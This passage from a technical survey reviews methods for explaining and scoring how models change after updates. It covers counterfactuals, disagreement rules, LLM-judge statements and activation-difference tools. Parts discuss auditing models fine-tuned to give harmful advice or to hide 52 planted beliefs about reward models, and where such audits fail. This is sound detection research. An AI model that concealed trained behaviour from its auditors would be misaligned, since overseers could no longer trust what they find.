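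$$\mathrm{kNN}(x_{\mathrm{cf}}) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{N}_k(x_{\mathrm{cf}})} \mathbb{1}[y_z = y'], \qquad k = 15$$

If 12 of the 15 applicants most similar to the counterfactual deserved a loan, the score is 0.8. Even the most similar applicants may be quite different from it, so the second measure estimates how densely cases with the desired label surround the counterfactual.

A counterfactual's plausibility score depends on the data it is compared with. Artelt and colleagues expect a plausible counterfactual to remain plausible after an update, because the overall shape of the data should not change much. Under drift that shape can change, so Kostrzewa and colleagues use only recent cases. When comparing two models, it is best to score both counterfactuals against the same cases. Otherwise one may look less plausible only because the data changed.

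Kostrzewa and colleagues also measure *validity*, the share of counterfactuals that still receive the desired prediction:

$$\mathrm{Val} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big[h'(x_{\mathrm{cf},i}) = y'_i\big]$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ excludes people who already get the desired outcome from the new model. In simulated data streams with gradual drift, counterfactuals left unchanged lost validity quickly as the model adapted.

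Validity is useful for evaluating change explanations because checking it requires no second search. If every old counterfactual still works on the new model but the tool reports different ones, the explanation may only reflect the tool's choice among several valid answers. In the linear example, the difference reflects a real change in the model, because the point (−0.01, 1) lies just past the old boundary, where the old model predicts −1 but the new model still predicts +1.

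The closest counterfactuals lie right next to the decision boundary, so a small movement of the boundary is enough to invalidate many of them, and low validity does not by itself show a large change. Kostrzewa and colleagues saw a trade-off between validity and closeness to the original input when they tuned a method that repairs old counterfactuals. A stronger correction raised average validity from 0.789 to 0.993, but it also raised the average distance from the original input from 0.428 to 0.557.

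Another solution is to compare the whole range of alternatives instead of single points. *ReasonX* uses rules to describe the inputs that would change a decision tree's prediction. In one example, the old tree and a retrained tree each had two rules for the same person. The retrained tree's rules were stricter, so some changes that would have worked before the update no longer did.

### Rules for where two classifiers disagree

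DeltaXplainer, the method of Rida and colleagues described earlier, fits a third model, a decision tree, to the disagreements and turns its branches into rules. The software merges repeated tests of the same feature into one interval. The user sets the minimum number of cases at the end of a branch, and a higher minimum gives fewer and broader rules.

Let $T$ be the test cases on which the models really disagree and $P$ the cases to which at least one rule applies. The main scores are

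$$\text{precision} = \frac{|T \cap P|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|T \cap P|}{|T|}$$

Precision measures correctness, and recall measures how much of the disagreement the rules describe. Rida and colleagues use *coverage* to mean the share of all cases, not just the disagreements, to which a rule applies. They also report the number of rules and their average length as rough measures of readability.

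They report accuracy too, but it is a poor metric when disagreements are rare. Suppose two models disagree on 200 of 10,000 inputs, or 2%. An explanation with no rules predicts no disagreements, so it is right about the other 9,800 inputs and has an accuracy of 98%. A second explanation identifies 100 of the 200 disagreements but also flags 150 inputs on which the models agree. Its accuracy is lower, at 97.5%, even though its recall is 50% and its precision is 40%, which is 20 times the precision of picking inputs at random. A set of rules is more accurate than an explanation with no rules only if its precision is above 50%.

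Rida and colleagues tested the method on three datasets: the electricity prices, the Agrawal loan data and forest cover types. They took 10,000 cases in order and split them at a random point between one third and two thirds of the way through. They trained one random forest on the first part. They then altered the features in the second part with random noise, a permutation of feature values, or a fixed shift, and trained another forest on both parts. The table gives averages over ten runs in which the end of each branch held at least 0.1% of the cases. The Agrawal results are for the first of three labelling rules.

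| Data | Alteration | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Noise | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 31.9 |
| Electricity | Permutation | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 302.6 |
| Electricity | Shift | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 34.2 |
| Forest cover | Noise | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 12.1 |
| Forest cover | Permutation | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 227.6 |
| Forest cover | Shift | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 13.6 |
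| Agrawal | Noise | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 3.2 |
| Agrawal | Permutation | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 236.9 |
| Agrawal | Shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The method works well when a shift makes the models disagree in one compact region. On the Agrawal data, a single rule with two conditions described the disagreement perfectly. The method does much worse with noise, where the rules for the Agrawal data were 99% accurate but found only 11% of the disagreements. For another labelling rule, they found 4% with a precision of 0.28, so they were probably less accurate than an empty explanation.

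The results do not include the disagreement rate $d$, but it follows from accuracy $A$, precision $p$ and recall $r$:

$$d = \frac{1 - A}{1 - 2r + r/p}$$

For the electricity data this gives about 5% with noise, 44% with permutation and 10% with the shift. These figures are rough, because the formula is exact only for a single run, but they still contradict the paper's description of the shift as the balanced case and of permutation as one where few predictions differ. A rule that applied to every case under permutation would have a precision of about 0.44, so the 303 rules with a precision of 0.55 are only a modest improvement. Raising the minimum to 10% of cases produced a shorter list that most people would prefer, with an average of 2.6 rules, a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.47.

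A high minimum can also hide a change completely. For the Agrawal data with noise, a minimum of 1% produced no rules in any run, as expected when the models disagree on only about 1% of cases. Rida and colleagues write that they did not compute scores when there were no rules, but they report an average accuracy of 0.38 for a setting where an empty explanation would be about 95% accurate. Runs without rules seem to have been included in that average as zeros. It would be clearer to report how many runs produced no rules, count their recall as zero and leave their precision undefined.

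### Comparing simplified copies of the models

*Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models* (Haldar, Saha and colleagues, 2023) uses *surrogates*, simple models trained to imitate more complicated ones, to show what two models each predict where they disagree. The obvious way to do this is to fit a small decision tree to each model and list the regions where the trees disagree. On 13 datasets with two model pairs each, this produced an average of 337 rules, because the two trees divided the data in different ways.

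Their own method grows one tree for both models. The models share the tests near the top, and the tree separates them only where one more test would sort one model's predictions perfectly. This reduced the average number of rules to 21 with about the same precision, but lowered recall by 23% on average. In one example, an advertising model predicted too many sales to people who did not own their homes. After its developers adjusted it to reduce this bias, the joint tree showed that it now predicted sales to some non-owners for whom the original had predicted none.

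Haldar and colleagues also compared the joint tree with a tree trained directly on the disagreements, as in DeltaXplainer. Across all 18 model pairs in the comparison, the mean *F1 score* (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.49 for the joint tree and 0.43 for the direct tree, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They report an average improvement of 90%, which is misleading because it averages percentage gains. Nearly two-thirds of it comes from one dataset, where F1 rose from 0.03 to 0.19 for one model pair and from 0.02 to 0.10 for the other. The better reason to use a joint tree is that it shows each model's prediction.

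Haldar and colleagues also report how often each pair of models disagrees, which they note is the precision that random guessing would achieve. For one pair that disagreed on 11% of cases, the joint tree had a precision of 10% and a recall of 2%. Its rules for that pair were no better than guessing, which would not have been obvious from the precision alone.

Nair, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *What Changed?*, fit a set of rules to each model, match the rules in one set with those in the other, and score each match in two ways. The statistical score is the number of cases that satisfy both rules divided by the number that satisfy either. The semantic score compares the rules' conditions. For example, no one satisfies both "over 26 with a master's degree" and "under 26 with a master's degree", so the statistical similarity of these rules is 0. Their semantic similarity is 0.625, because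 one condition is identical and the other concerns the same feature. The statistical score is the right one for claims about who is affected.

Small changes in the data can produce completely different rules, so Nair and colleagues add a penalty for dropping old ones. To test the method, they flipped the labels of cases covered by one rule, retrained the model and checked whether the method marked that rule as changed. It did so in almost every case when they flipped most of the labels and kept the penalty small. With a large penalty, the method kept old rules that the data no longer supported. The test does not count rules that the method wrongly marks as changed, so a method that marked every rule would get a perfect score.

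Surrogates also add their own errors. In one comparison by Nair and colleagues, one rule set matched its model's predictions on 94% of cases and the other matched its model's on 81%. The disagreement between the rule sets could therefore differ from the disagreement between the models by up to 25 percentage points. Evaluators should check such rules against the original models' predictions.

### Searching for the strongest differences

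A person reviewing an update may care more about the few groups it affects most than about a complete list of disagreements. In *Controversy Rules*, Zeev-Ben-Mordehai, Duivesteijn and Pechenizkiy (2018) search for groups with a short description, such as people under 30 with at least two children, on which several classifiers disagree unusually often. The simplest score for two classifiers is their disagreement rate within the group. Each group must contain at least 4% of the cases, so if two classifiers disagree on only 2% of cases overall, their disagreement rate within a group can be at most 50%.

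Another of their scores looks for consistent differences. For two models it is

$$\varphi = (\text{disagreement rate}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(H_{\mathrm{old}} + H_{\mathrm{new}})$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a model's predictions within the group. It is 0 if the model gives everyone the same answer and 1 if it accepts exactly half. A group that the old model always rejects and the new one always accepts gets the maximum score of 1. If each model accepts half the group and they disagree on everyone, the score is 0, since there is no consistent direction. But the score is also 0 if the old model rejects everyone and the new one accepts half, a change that a bank would certainly want to know about. It is therefore safer to report the disagreement rate as well.

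*Heavy Sets with Applications to Interpretable Machine Learning Diagnostics* proposes a more general search, which weights each case by how much the models differ on it and finds a simple region with the largest total or average weight. Maximising the average favours small groups in which almost every case is affected, while maximising the total can favour a larger group with a weaker effect.

All these searches for disagreement find nothing if the two models agree on every available case. Counterfactuals could supply cases of disagreement, because the models disagree on any counterfactual that works on one and fails on the other. In the linear example, both models predict +1 for (2, 1) but disagree on (−0.01, 1). An evaluator could add both models' counterfactuals to the data, remove the implausible ones and fit the rules again. None of these studies tested this combination. The evaluator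 would also need to report the rules' precision and recall separately for real cases, because counterfactuals lie close to a boundary, where even a trivial update can cause disagreement.

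## Scoring written descriptions of how a language model's behaviour changed

A sentence such as "the new model gives more cautious advice" is harder to check than a rule about a small classifier. An evaluator can check the rule by counting the cases it covers, but someone has to read the new model's responses to decide whether the sentence fits them. With hundreds of responses and dozens of sentences, researchers usually give this job to an LLM judge, so the score depends on the judge and the prompts as well as on the two models.

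### From paired responses to tested statements

Kempf and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash to list the differences between the two models' responses to each prompt and to condense each group of similar differences into a statement. Before grouping, software replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" end up in the same group. The statement attributes the behaviour to the model named in most of the group's differences. The researchers drop the group if that model is named in less than 65% of them, since an even split would mean that responses vary in this way but the models do not differ.

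A statement written to fit 1,000 pairs of responses will fit some of them by chance, so the researchers test the statements on the 500 held-back prompts. The judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, assesses up to ten statements at a time. The researchers do not tell it which model a statement names, and they randomly swap the order of the responses because judges can favour one position.

### Frequency, accuracy and a score that mixes them

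Let $J_i(h)$ be 1 if the judge picks the model that statement $h$ names on prompt $i$, −1 if it picks the other model, and 0 if it picks neither. For $n$ prompts, the frequency $f$ and accuracy $\mathrm{acc}$ introduced earlier are

$$f(h) = \frac{|\{i : J_i(h) \neq 0\}|}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}(h) = \frac{|\{i : J_i(h) = 1\}|}{|\{i : J_i(h) \neq 0\}|}$$

Earlier work used a single number. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, had a judge mark whether each response showed a behaviour, then subtracted one model's rate from the other's. Kempf and colleagues write the equivalent for their own judge as

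$$\mathrm{vfd}(h) = \frac{|\{i : J_i(h) = 1\}| - |\{i : J_i(h) = -1\}|}{n} = f(h)\,\big(2\,\mathrm{acc}(h) - 1\big)$$

This number, the *frequency difference*, can give the same score to very different statements. The earlier statement about harmful advice, which describes something rare and serious, applied to 17 of the 500 prompts and was always right, so it scores 17/500, or 0.034. A statement that applied to 499 prompts and was right on 258 of them would also score 0.034, although its accuracy of 51.7% is barely better than chance.

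The Wilson interval is a confidence interval for a proportion that still works when the sample is small or the observed proportion is 100%. For 17 right out of 17, the 95% interval runs from about 82% to 100%. For 258 out of 499, it runs from 47% to 56%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

Frequency measures how often the judge sees a difference between two responses, not how often a model shows the behaviour. It would be close to zero if both models gave equally harmful advice on the same prompts. The judge's instructions also raise frequency. The judge may answer "neither" at once if a statement applies to neither response, but if both responses seem to fit about equally well, it must first apply four tie-breaking rules. A vague statement will therefore probably get a high frequency, with many verdicts that are close to guesses. When a statement has a high frequency and a middling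 accuracy, it is worth reading some of the responses to see whether the judge had any basis for its verdicts.

### Interestingness, abstraction and acceptance

Some statements are accurate and frequent but not useful. To find the useful ones, Kempf and colleagues have three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4) rate each statement from 1 to 5 for *interestingness* and *abstraction*, and average the ratings. They instruct the raters to assume that the statement is true. Interestingness covers how much the difference matters, how surprising and testable it is, and whether it suggests a next step. Abstraction depends on how much text someone would have to read to check the statement, from a single token at 1 to a whole response at 4 or 5.

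A description can be too specific or too abstract. "Model A uses '|' more often" is too narrow to be much help, and "Model A produces better responses" is too vague to act on, so a higher average level of abstraction doesn't make a method better.

The *acceptance rate* is the share of a method's statements that the judge confirms on the same responses they were derived from. Kempf and colleagues remove statements that fail this check before the held-out test, which affects the other scores. A method could produce many bad statements and still get a high average accuracy, so the acceptance rate should be reported alongside the accuracy.

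The table shows some of their statements, shortened, with the frequency difference calculated from the formula above. "LM" marks statements from the method already described, and "SAE" marks those from a method based on a sparse autoencoder, explained below.

| Model pair | Method | The named model ... | Accuracy | Frequency | Frequency difference | Interest | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
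| Qwen, fine-tuned | LM | gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.034 | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | LM | gives much shorter responses | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.730 | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | SAE | uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful acts | 91.1% | 9.0% | 0.074 | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | LM | invents facts | 72.0% | 26.5% | 0.117 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
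| Gemini preview | LM | uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% | 0.106 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini preview | SAE | uses more pipe and hyphen characters for tables | 95.7% | 9.2% | 0.084 | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| Gemini preview | LM | structures responses with headings and sections | 70.0% | 87.4% | 0.350 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Ranking by frequency difference puts the shorter responses ahead of the harmful advice, with a difference more than twenty times as large. The interestingness ratings have a different problem. The plain statement about harmful advice got 2.67, while the one about connecting words such as "as" and "or" in harmful sentences got 4.33, though few people would care about those words. The raters may have treated the odd grammatical detail as a sign of specificity or novelty. These relative ratings look wrong, although Kempf and colleagues trust relative ratings and advise against reading much into absolute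 ones.

### Three model pairs

The Qwen model in the table is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that earlier researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Such narrow training can also make a model misbehave on unrelated topics. Both methods identified the harmful advice, but only the LM method reported the change most users would see first, a drop in average response length from 495.8 tokens to 68.1.

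Both methods missed the assumption in the Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues checked that the training had worked and found that the assumption did appear in answers to questions such as what to wear to a wedding. The problem was the prompts: another language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 as likely to bring out an assumption about gender. The researchers then sampled 200 more responses per model to each of those 57, and a judge found the assumption in fewer than 7% of them for both the fine-tuned and unmodified models. At that rate, each model's initial set of 1,000 responses would contain about four examples. A further 513 prompts, chosen from almost 20,000 for their relevance to gender, showed no clear difference between the models either.

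The wedding question shows that the right prompt can bring out this difference in the model's output. This suggests a milder conclusion than that of Kempf and colleagues, who treat the difference as one that outputs do not reveal. Picking the most suitable prompts from ordinary chat logs did not bring it out, so an evaluator would have had to write new ones.

The last pair was two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable version and a preview from September 2025. Nobody had planted a change, so there was no known correct description to score against. Both methods described the preview as using more tables, headings and lists, and the LM method also described the stable version as more narrative. The researchers then counted and found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's, and typeset equations in 5.2% and 11.1%.

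The judge's frequency for the statement about tables was 11.4% (57 of the 500 prompts), and the judge picked the preview on 55 of those 57. The net difference is 10.6 percentage points, give or take about 3, which agrees well with the 13.2 found by direct count. This agreement is the best evidence in the study that the judge's figures measure something real, because the direct count doesn't involve a judge. Evaluators should use a direct count whenever a statement concerns something that software can count.

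The typical statement about the Gemini releases was much less reliable than the one about tables. Average accuracy was 63.4% for the LM method and 72.3% for the SAE method, compared with over 87% for both methods on the two fine-tuned models. Differences between releases may be subtler than those that narrow training produces. If so, testing a method on planted changes will overstate how well it works on ordinary updates.

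Release notes are not a reliable substitute for such comparisons. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that eight of nine model providers publish release notes or changelogs, but far fewer use them to record behaviour changes in a model that keeps its name. An evaluator should also save the responses and use dated version names where the provider offers them, because the "old" model may otherwise change before anyone can repeat the test.

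### Language models and sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, almost all of them zero for any given token. Many of the features match a recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs. Jiang and colleagues pass the responses of the two models they compare to a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and apply the autoencoder to the reader's activations. They calculate how often each of about 61,500 labelled features is active in each model's responses. A language model then turns the features whose frequencies differ most into statements. The method also works for closed models, because it requires only their responses.

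Kempf and colleagues changed this method by giving the reader the prompt as well as the response, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after a question about hurting a friend than after one about helping a friend.

The two studies differ on which approach is better. Jiang and colleagues report that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) found bigger differences than their two language-model baselines, at a half to an eighth of the cost. Kempf and colleagues found the approaches similar in accuracy, frequency and interestingness. Their language-model method produced more abstract statements, with average abstraction scores of 3.8 to 4.3, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE method, and usually had a higher acceptance rate. On the Gemma pair, the SAE method generated 40 statements, but its frequency results cover only 15.

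Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups compared the methods. Jiang and colleagues used average frequency differences, which favour common behaviours, and allowed each method at most ten statements. Kempf and colleagues improved the LM method and asked the SAE method for 40 statements, which presumably forced it to use weaker features. They describe the two methods as closely matched on the Gemini releases, although the SAE method's average accuracy was nine points higher there. Three model pairs are too few to say which method is more accurate, but the difference in abstraction is much more consistent.

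Response length may also distort the SAE method's results, which neither study tests. The method counts a feature as active if it fires anywhere in a response, so a feature is more likely to count as active in a longer response. If a feature fired independently on 0.5% of tokens under both models, it would be active in about 29% of 68-token responses and 92% of 496-token responses. For the Qwen pair, length alone could account for a large share of the gaps. The judge should reject some of these spurious differences, but cutting responses to the same length before comparing them would be better.

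Comparing many models takes less computation with a sparse autoencoder, because it processes each response once and the result can be reused in every comparison. A language model that reads pairs would have to start again for each pair. Jiang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to track changes across five OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5. Each generation discussed trade-offs more often than the last, and from GPT-4.1 onwards the models started ending responses with personalised offers of further help.

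### VibeCheck and what later work changed

Both approaches draw heavily on an earlier system, *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024). A "vibe" is an axis along which two responses can differ, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o proposes axes from a small sample of responses. Two other language models then judge each pair of responses once in each order, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The system drops an axis if the judges barely agree or if its *separability score* is below 0.05.

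The separability score is the average verdict, where each verdict is −1, 0 or 1. It equals the frequency difference apart from its sign, so it mixes frequency and accuracy in the same way. The statement about harmful advice scored 0.034, and the filter would have removed it. A cut-off like this is reasonable for describing a model's usual style but unsuitable for finding rare dangerous behaviour.

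Dunlap and colleagues also score the axes as a set. *Model-matching accuracy* is how often a simple classifier, trained on the verdicts, can tell which model wrote which response on new prompts. *Preference-prediction accuracy* is how often a similar classifier predicts which response the user preferred. They compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous responses. The axes predicted the model with 80% accuracy and the preference with 61%. A ready-made list of ten axes predicted preferences about as well, but predicted the model with only 72% accuracy.

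Model matching tests whether a description distinguishes two models, not whether it is complete or important. On mathematics problems, matching accuracy reached 97% for Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. One of the axes was whether the response labelled its steps with headings such as "## Step 1", and a habit like that could alone account for most of the 97%. Preference prediction is useful for product decisions but has little bearing on truth. An updated model could start giving dangerous advice in a friendlier tone, and users might well prefer it.

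*VibeCheck* compares its system's findings with a list of differences that people had found, a test that deserves wider use. The list came from earlier research in which 200 people compared answers by humans and by ChatGPT, and it contained ten differences. The system found most of them but missed two, one of which was that ChatGPT may make up facts. Dunlap and colleagues blame the model that proposed the axes, since it has the same weakness. Comparison with a human list gives at least a rough measure of coverage for models with no planted change, which none of the five measures of Kempf and colleagues can provide.

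Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, made the test stricter in other ways. They sort the prompts into groups on related subjects and write one statement per group. A judge then sees the statement and a single response from a held-out prompt, without knowing its source, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the response matches the description of one of the models. The score is the *AUC* (area under the curve):

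$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_1 > s_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_1 = s_2)$$

Here $s_1$ is the rating of a random response from that model and $s_2$ the rating of a random response from the other, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The researchers keep a statement only if its AUC is significantly above 0.5 after correcting for testing many statements. They also calculate the AUC on the other groups of prompts to check whether the difference is general or tied to one subject.

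A test of the whole procedure used 36 personas, each planted in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by adding an instruction, such as to answer like a believer in Hinduism. In every run, at least one of the 35 groups of prompts about other personas produced a statement that named the planted persona, and on average 65% of the groups did. Opposition to LGBTQ rights was the hardest to recover, at 10% of groups, probably because the model rarely expressed it.

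In this experiment, statements that named the planted persona had an average AUC of 0.96, and those that did not still averaged 0.90. A high AUC therefore shows that a statement can distinguish the models, but not that it describes what the experimenter changed.

Bundling several differences into one statement makes this worse. Statements can run to 100 words, and a whole statement passes if one or two of the differences it lists separate the models well. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that a validated statement may contain inaccurate clauses. When they shortened one statement by hand, its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.75, although the AUC of another rose slightly. Splitting each statement into single claims and testing them separately would be safer, and it would not cost much, since generating and testing a statement costs about nine cents.

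### Choosing the prompts

Pope and colleagues applied their method to three real changes: training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, editing ten facts in Llama 3 8B, and training Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter. Their three sets of prompts were questions about whether the model would say a given statement about values or personality, openings of Wikipedia sentences for it to finish, and questions about common misconceptions. The table gives the number of statements that passed, averaged over three runs.

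| Change | Values and personality (of 135) | Wikipedia openings (of 50) | Misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

Someone who tested the forgetful model only on values and personality would have reported no change. But on the Wikipedia openings, it left blanks, gave vaguer answers and made more factual mistakes. The damage was real but mild, since no statement had an AUC above 0.644.

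A frequency always belongs to a particular set of prompts. If a share $w_k$ of the prompts is of type $k$, and a statement applies to a share $f_k$ of that type, then

$$f = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

Suppose a behaviour appears on 60% of medical questions and nowhere else. If 2% of ordinary prompts are medical, it will appear on 1.2% of ordinary prompts, or about 6 in 500. On a purely medical set, it would appear on 300 in 500. Both figures are correct, but only the 1.2% measures how often ordinary users would encounter the behaviour.

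The value of a difference can also depend on the kind of prompt. Dunlap and colleagues found that humour and expressive emotion were associated with higher user preference on writing prompts but lower preference on science and coding prompts, a pattern that averaging over both kinds would hide.

Some prompt sets are designed to make models disagree. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave twelve models more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values. In scenarios with high disagreement, responses were 5 to 13 times as likely to violate the developers' written rules. *PromptSplit* (2026) looks for the categories of prompts on which two models diverge. Prompts selected for disagreement are good for discovering differences, but they can't be used to estimate how common those differences are. To do both, an evaluator needs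 a targeted set to generate statements about differences and a random sample of real use to measure how often those differences occur.

### True statements that miss the change

Raters found most of the statements in the study by Kempf and colleagues not very interesting, with average ratings between 1.8 and 2.7 out of 5. One remedy is to prompt for more interesting statements. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) rewrote the *VibeCheck* instructions to request deeper tendencies instead of surface traits. Pope and colleagues tell their language model which themes it has already covered and ask for something else. In one comparison on the DeepSeek-R1 imitation, this instruction made the wording slightly more varied but cut the average AUC from 0.755 to 0.702 and the number of validated statements from 124 to 117. That seems a reasonable trade-off if the alternative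 is a long list of statements that repeat that the responses are shorter.

Whether a change is trivial also depends on the reader. The raters gave the statement about tables the lowest possible score, but a company whose app cannot display tables would want to know about it before switching to the preview.

Side effects cause a different kind of confusion when the planted change is known. For the Harry Potter model, none of the validated statements mentioned Harry Potter. They described incomplete and incorrect answers about other subjects. Counting any true statement as a success would wrongly suggest that the method had found the planted change, while counting only the planted change would mark as failures statements that a developer would want. The edited model shows why such statements are useful. Its personality barely shifted on a standard yes-or-no test, but its free responses kept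 drifting into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. One of its ten edits had involved Albania's capital, Tirana.

The simplest solution is to sort statements into three groups and report the size of each: those that name the planted change, those that are true but describe something else, and those that fail on new prompts. The Gemma model would then have no statements in the first group and several, describing side effects, in the second, which accurately describes what happened.

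A method that uses only responses cannot describe a difference that never appears in them, and it can easily miss one that appears rarely. If a behaviour occurs in none of 500 responses, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of responses). For a chatbot with a million conversations a day, that would be about 6,000 cases daily. Halving this limit takes twice as many responses. Some changes may show up sooner inside the model, since fine-tuning can shift the scores of tokens that the model does not choose. Kocher and colleagues found that these shifts can reveal a change even on unrelated text.

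## Scoring explanations taken from a model's internals

An explanation taken from inside a language model usually consists of tokens, features or directions. A token such as "Kotlin" is neither true nor false until someone says what it means. Researchers therefore score these explanations by checking whether the tokens relate to the planted change, whether they help an investigator identify it, whether they improve predictions of the model's decisions, and whether altering a feature alters the model's behaviour.

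All of these methods require more access to the models than comparing their responses does. The least demanding method compares logits, the raw scores that both models give to every token in a shared vocabulary. It doesn't require the models' activations or weights, but a chat window doesn't show the logits.

### Whether the tokens are relevant

The *Activation Difference Lens* (ADL) is the method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that averages the difference between two models' activations on unrelated text. One of its ways of turning the result into tokens is *Patchscope*. The software inserts the difference at the end of a prompt in which every word appears twice with an arrow in between, and records what the model predicts next. For each of the first five positions in the text, the researchers took the 20 highest-ranked tokens. GPT-5-mini,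 which had a description of the fine-tuning and a list of the most frequent tokens in its data, marked each token as relevant or irrelevant. If $V_j$ is the set of tokens at position $j$, the score is

$$\text{relevance} = \max_{j} \frac{|\{v \in V_j : v \text{ is relevant}\}|}{20}$$

Scores ranged from 20% to 80% across the models.

Taking the best of five positions inflates the score. If the judge marked unrelated tokens as relevant 5% of the time at random, the average score would be about 11%. The researchers computed baselines in the same way from each model's own activations, so the gap between a score and its baseline is more informative than the score alone. Accidental overlap also inflated the scores of models with false facts about code comments, because many coding tokens appeared at the first position, so the researchers excluded these models from the main comparison.

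Kocher and colleagues use a similar judge for *Diff Mining*, their method of ranking the tokens that fine-tuning boosts most. They recommend running both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts and counting how often each token is among the 100 with the largest increase. They show the judge the resulting list in three random orders and average its verdicts.

Diff Mining's tokens were more relevant than ADL's on versions of Qwen3 1.7B that had learned false facts about cake baking. This held at every dilution tested, from zero to two web texts mixed in for each training document. However, the result comes from one small model and one topic. The comparison also used the version of ADL that relies on the logit lens, although ADL had done better with Patchscope in its original tests, so it remains open whether Diff Mining beats ADL at its best.

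A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted beliefs about what *reward models* prefer. (A reward model scores another model's responses during training.) Further training had taught the model to hide them. Diff Mining's list contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. One was "chocolate", which matches the belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. This would give an investigator a good start, but the count is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 52 beliefs an unrelated list would match. The beliefs cover chemical elements, several programming languages, poetry and mathematics, so some matches are likely by chance. A match also gives only the subject of a belief, so an investigator who saw "Kotlin" wouldn't learn that the planted belief is about nullable types in Kotlin code.

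The choice of text matters here, as it did for prompts. Colour words came up with multilingual text but not with ordinary English web text, and one of the beliefs is that reward models prefer Spanish responses that mention a colour.

Like the scores for written descriptions, relevance scores can count a real side effect of training as an error because it is not the planted change. Kocher and colleagues analysed a model trained on both cake baking and Python comments, using a method that groups tokens that rise together. One group was about cakes and another about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, such as "ATERIAL" and "PLICATION", which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents. In other models, mixing in web text had the side effect of boosting pornographic tokens.

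The judge is also given the answer, unlike an investigator. An investigator who sees four relevant tokens among 20 might identify the change, or might be misled by the other 16.

### What an investigator gains

A more practical test is to give the explanation to an investigator who doesn't know what changed and compare their results with those of an investigator who doesn't have the explanation. The comparison is fair only if both have the same access to the models.

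In the tests of ADL, the investigator was an agent based on GPT-5. It received the tokens and, for each of 20 prompts, one steered and one ordinary response. It could then send a limited number of its own prompts to both models. The baseline agent received ordinary responses to the same 20 prompts and could send up to 50 of its own. A grader given the true change scored each agent's final description from 1 to 5. The table covers all 33 models.

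| What the agent had | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary responses only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The first row is the most informative, because that agent could not prompt the models and had to rely on the explanation. It still did far better than an agent with 50 prompts. When the researchers repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and with two more graders, access to ADL was still the main reason for higher grades.

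A grade of 2 is fairly easy to reach. For a model with false facts about baking, it requires only naming the topic, while higher grades require specific facts such as an oven temperature of 450°F. The agent therefore usually found the subject but described the change in detail in less than a third of cases. The paper's abstract describes ADL as over 30 times better at identifying specific details, but the ratio is this large because the baseline is close to zero. The gain also depends on how well the change is hidden. The baseline agents did very well on models trained to play a secret-word game, because those models openly reveal the game.

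Kocher and colleagues gave the same kind of agent the tokens from Diff Mining. On the cake-baking models, the agent's average grade was higher than with ADL at every dilution. The improvement matters most for the diluted models, where agents with ADL had struggled to identify even the topic.

A correct guess shows that the explanation contained a useful clue, but not that the rest of it was true. One token such as "cake" could be enough for GPT-5 even if the other 99 were noise. An explanation that helps on average can also mislead in some cases. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for reading a model's internals lowered their agent's success on some models. These scores also depend on how researchers planted the change.

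### Predicting decisions the investigator has not seen

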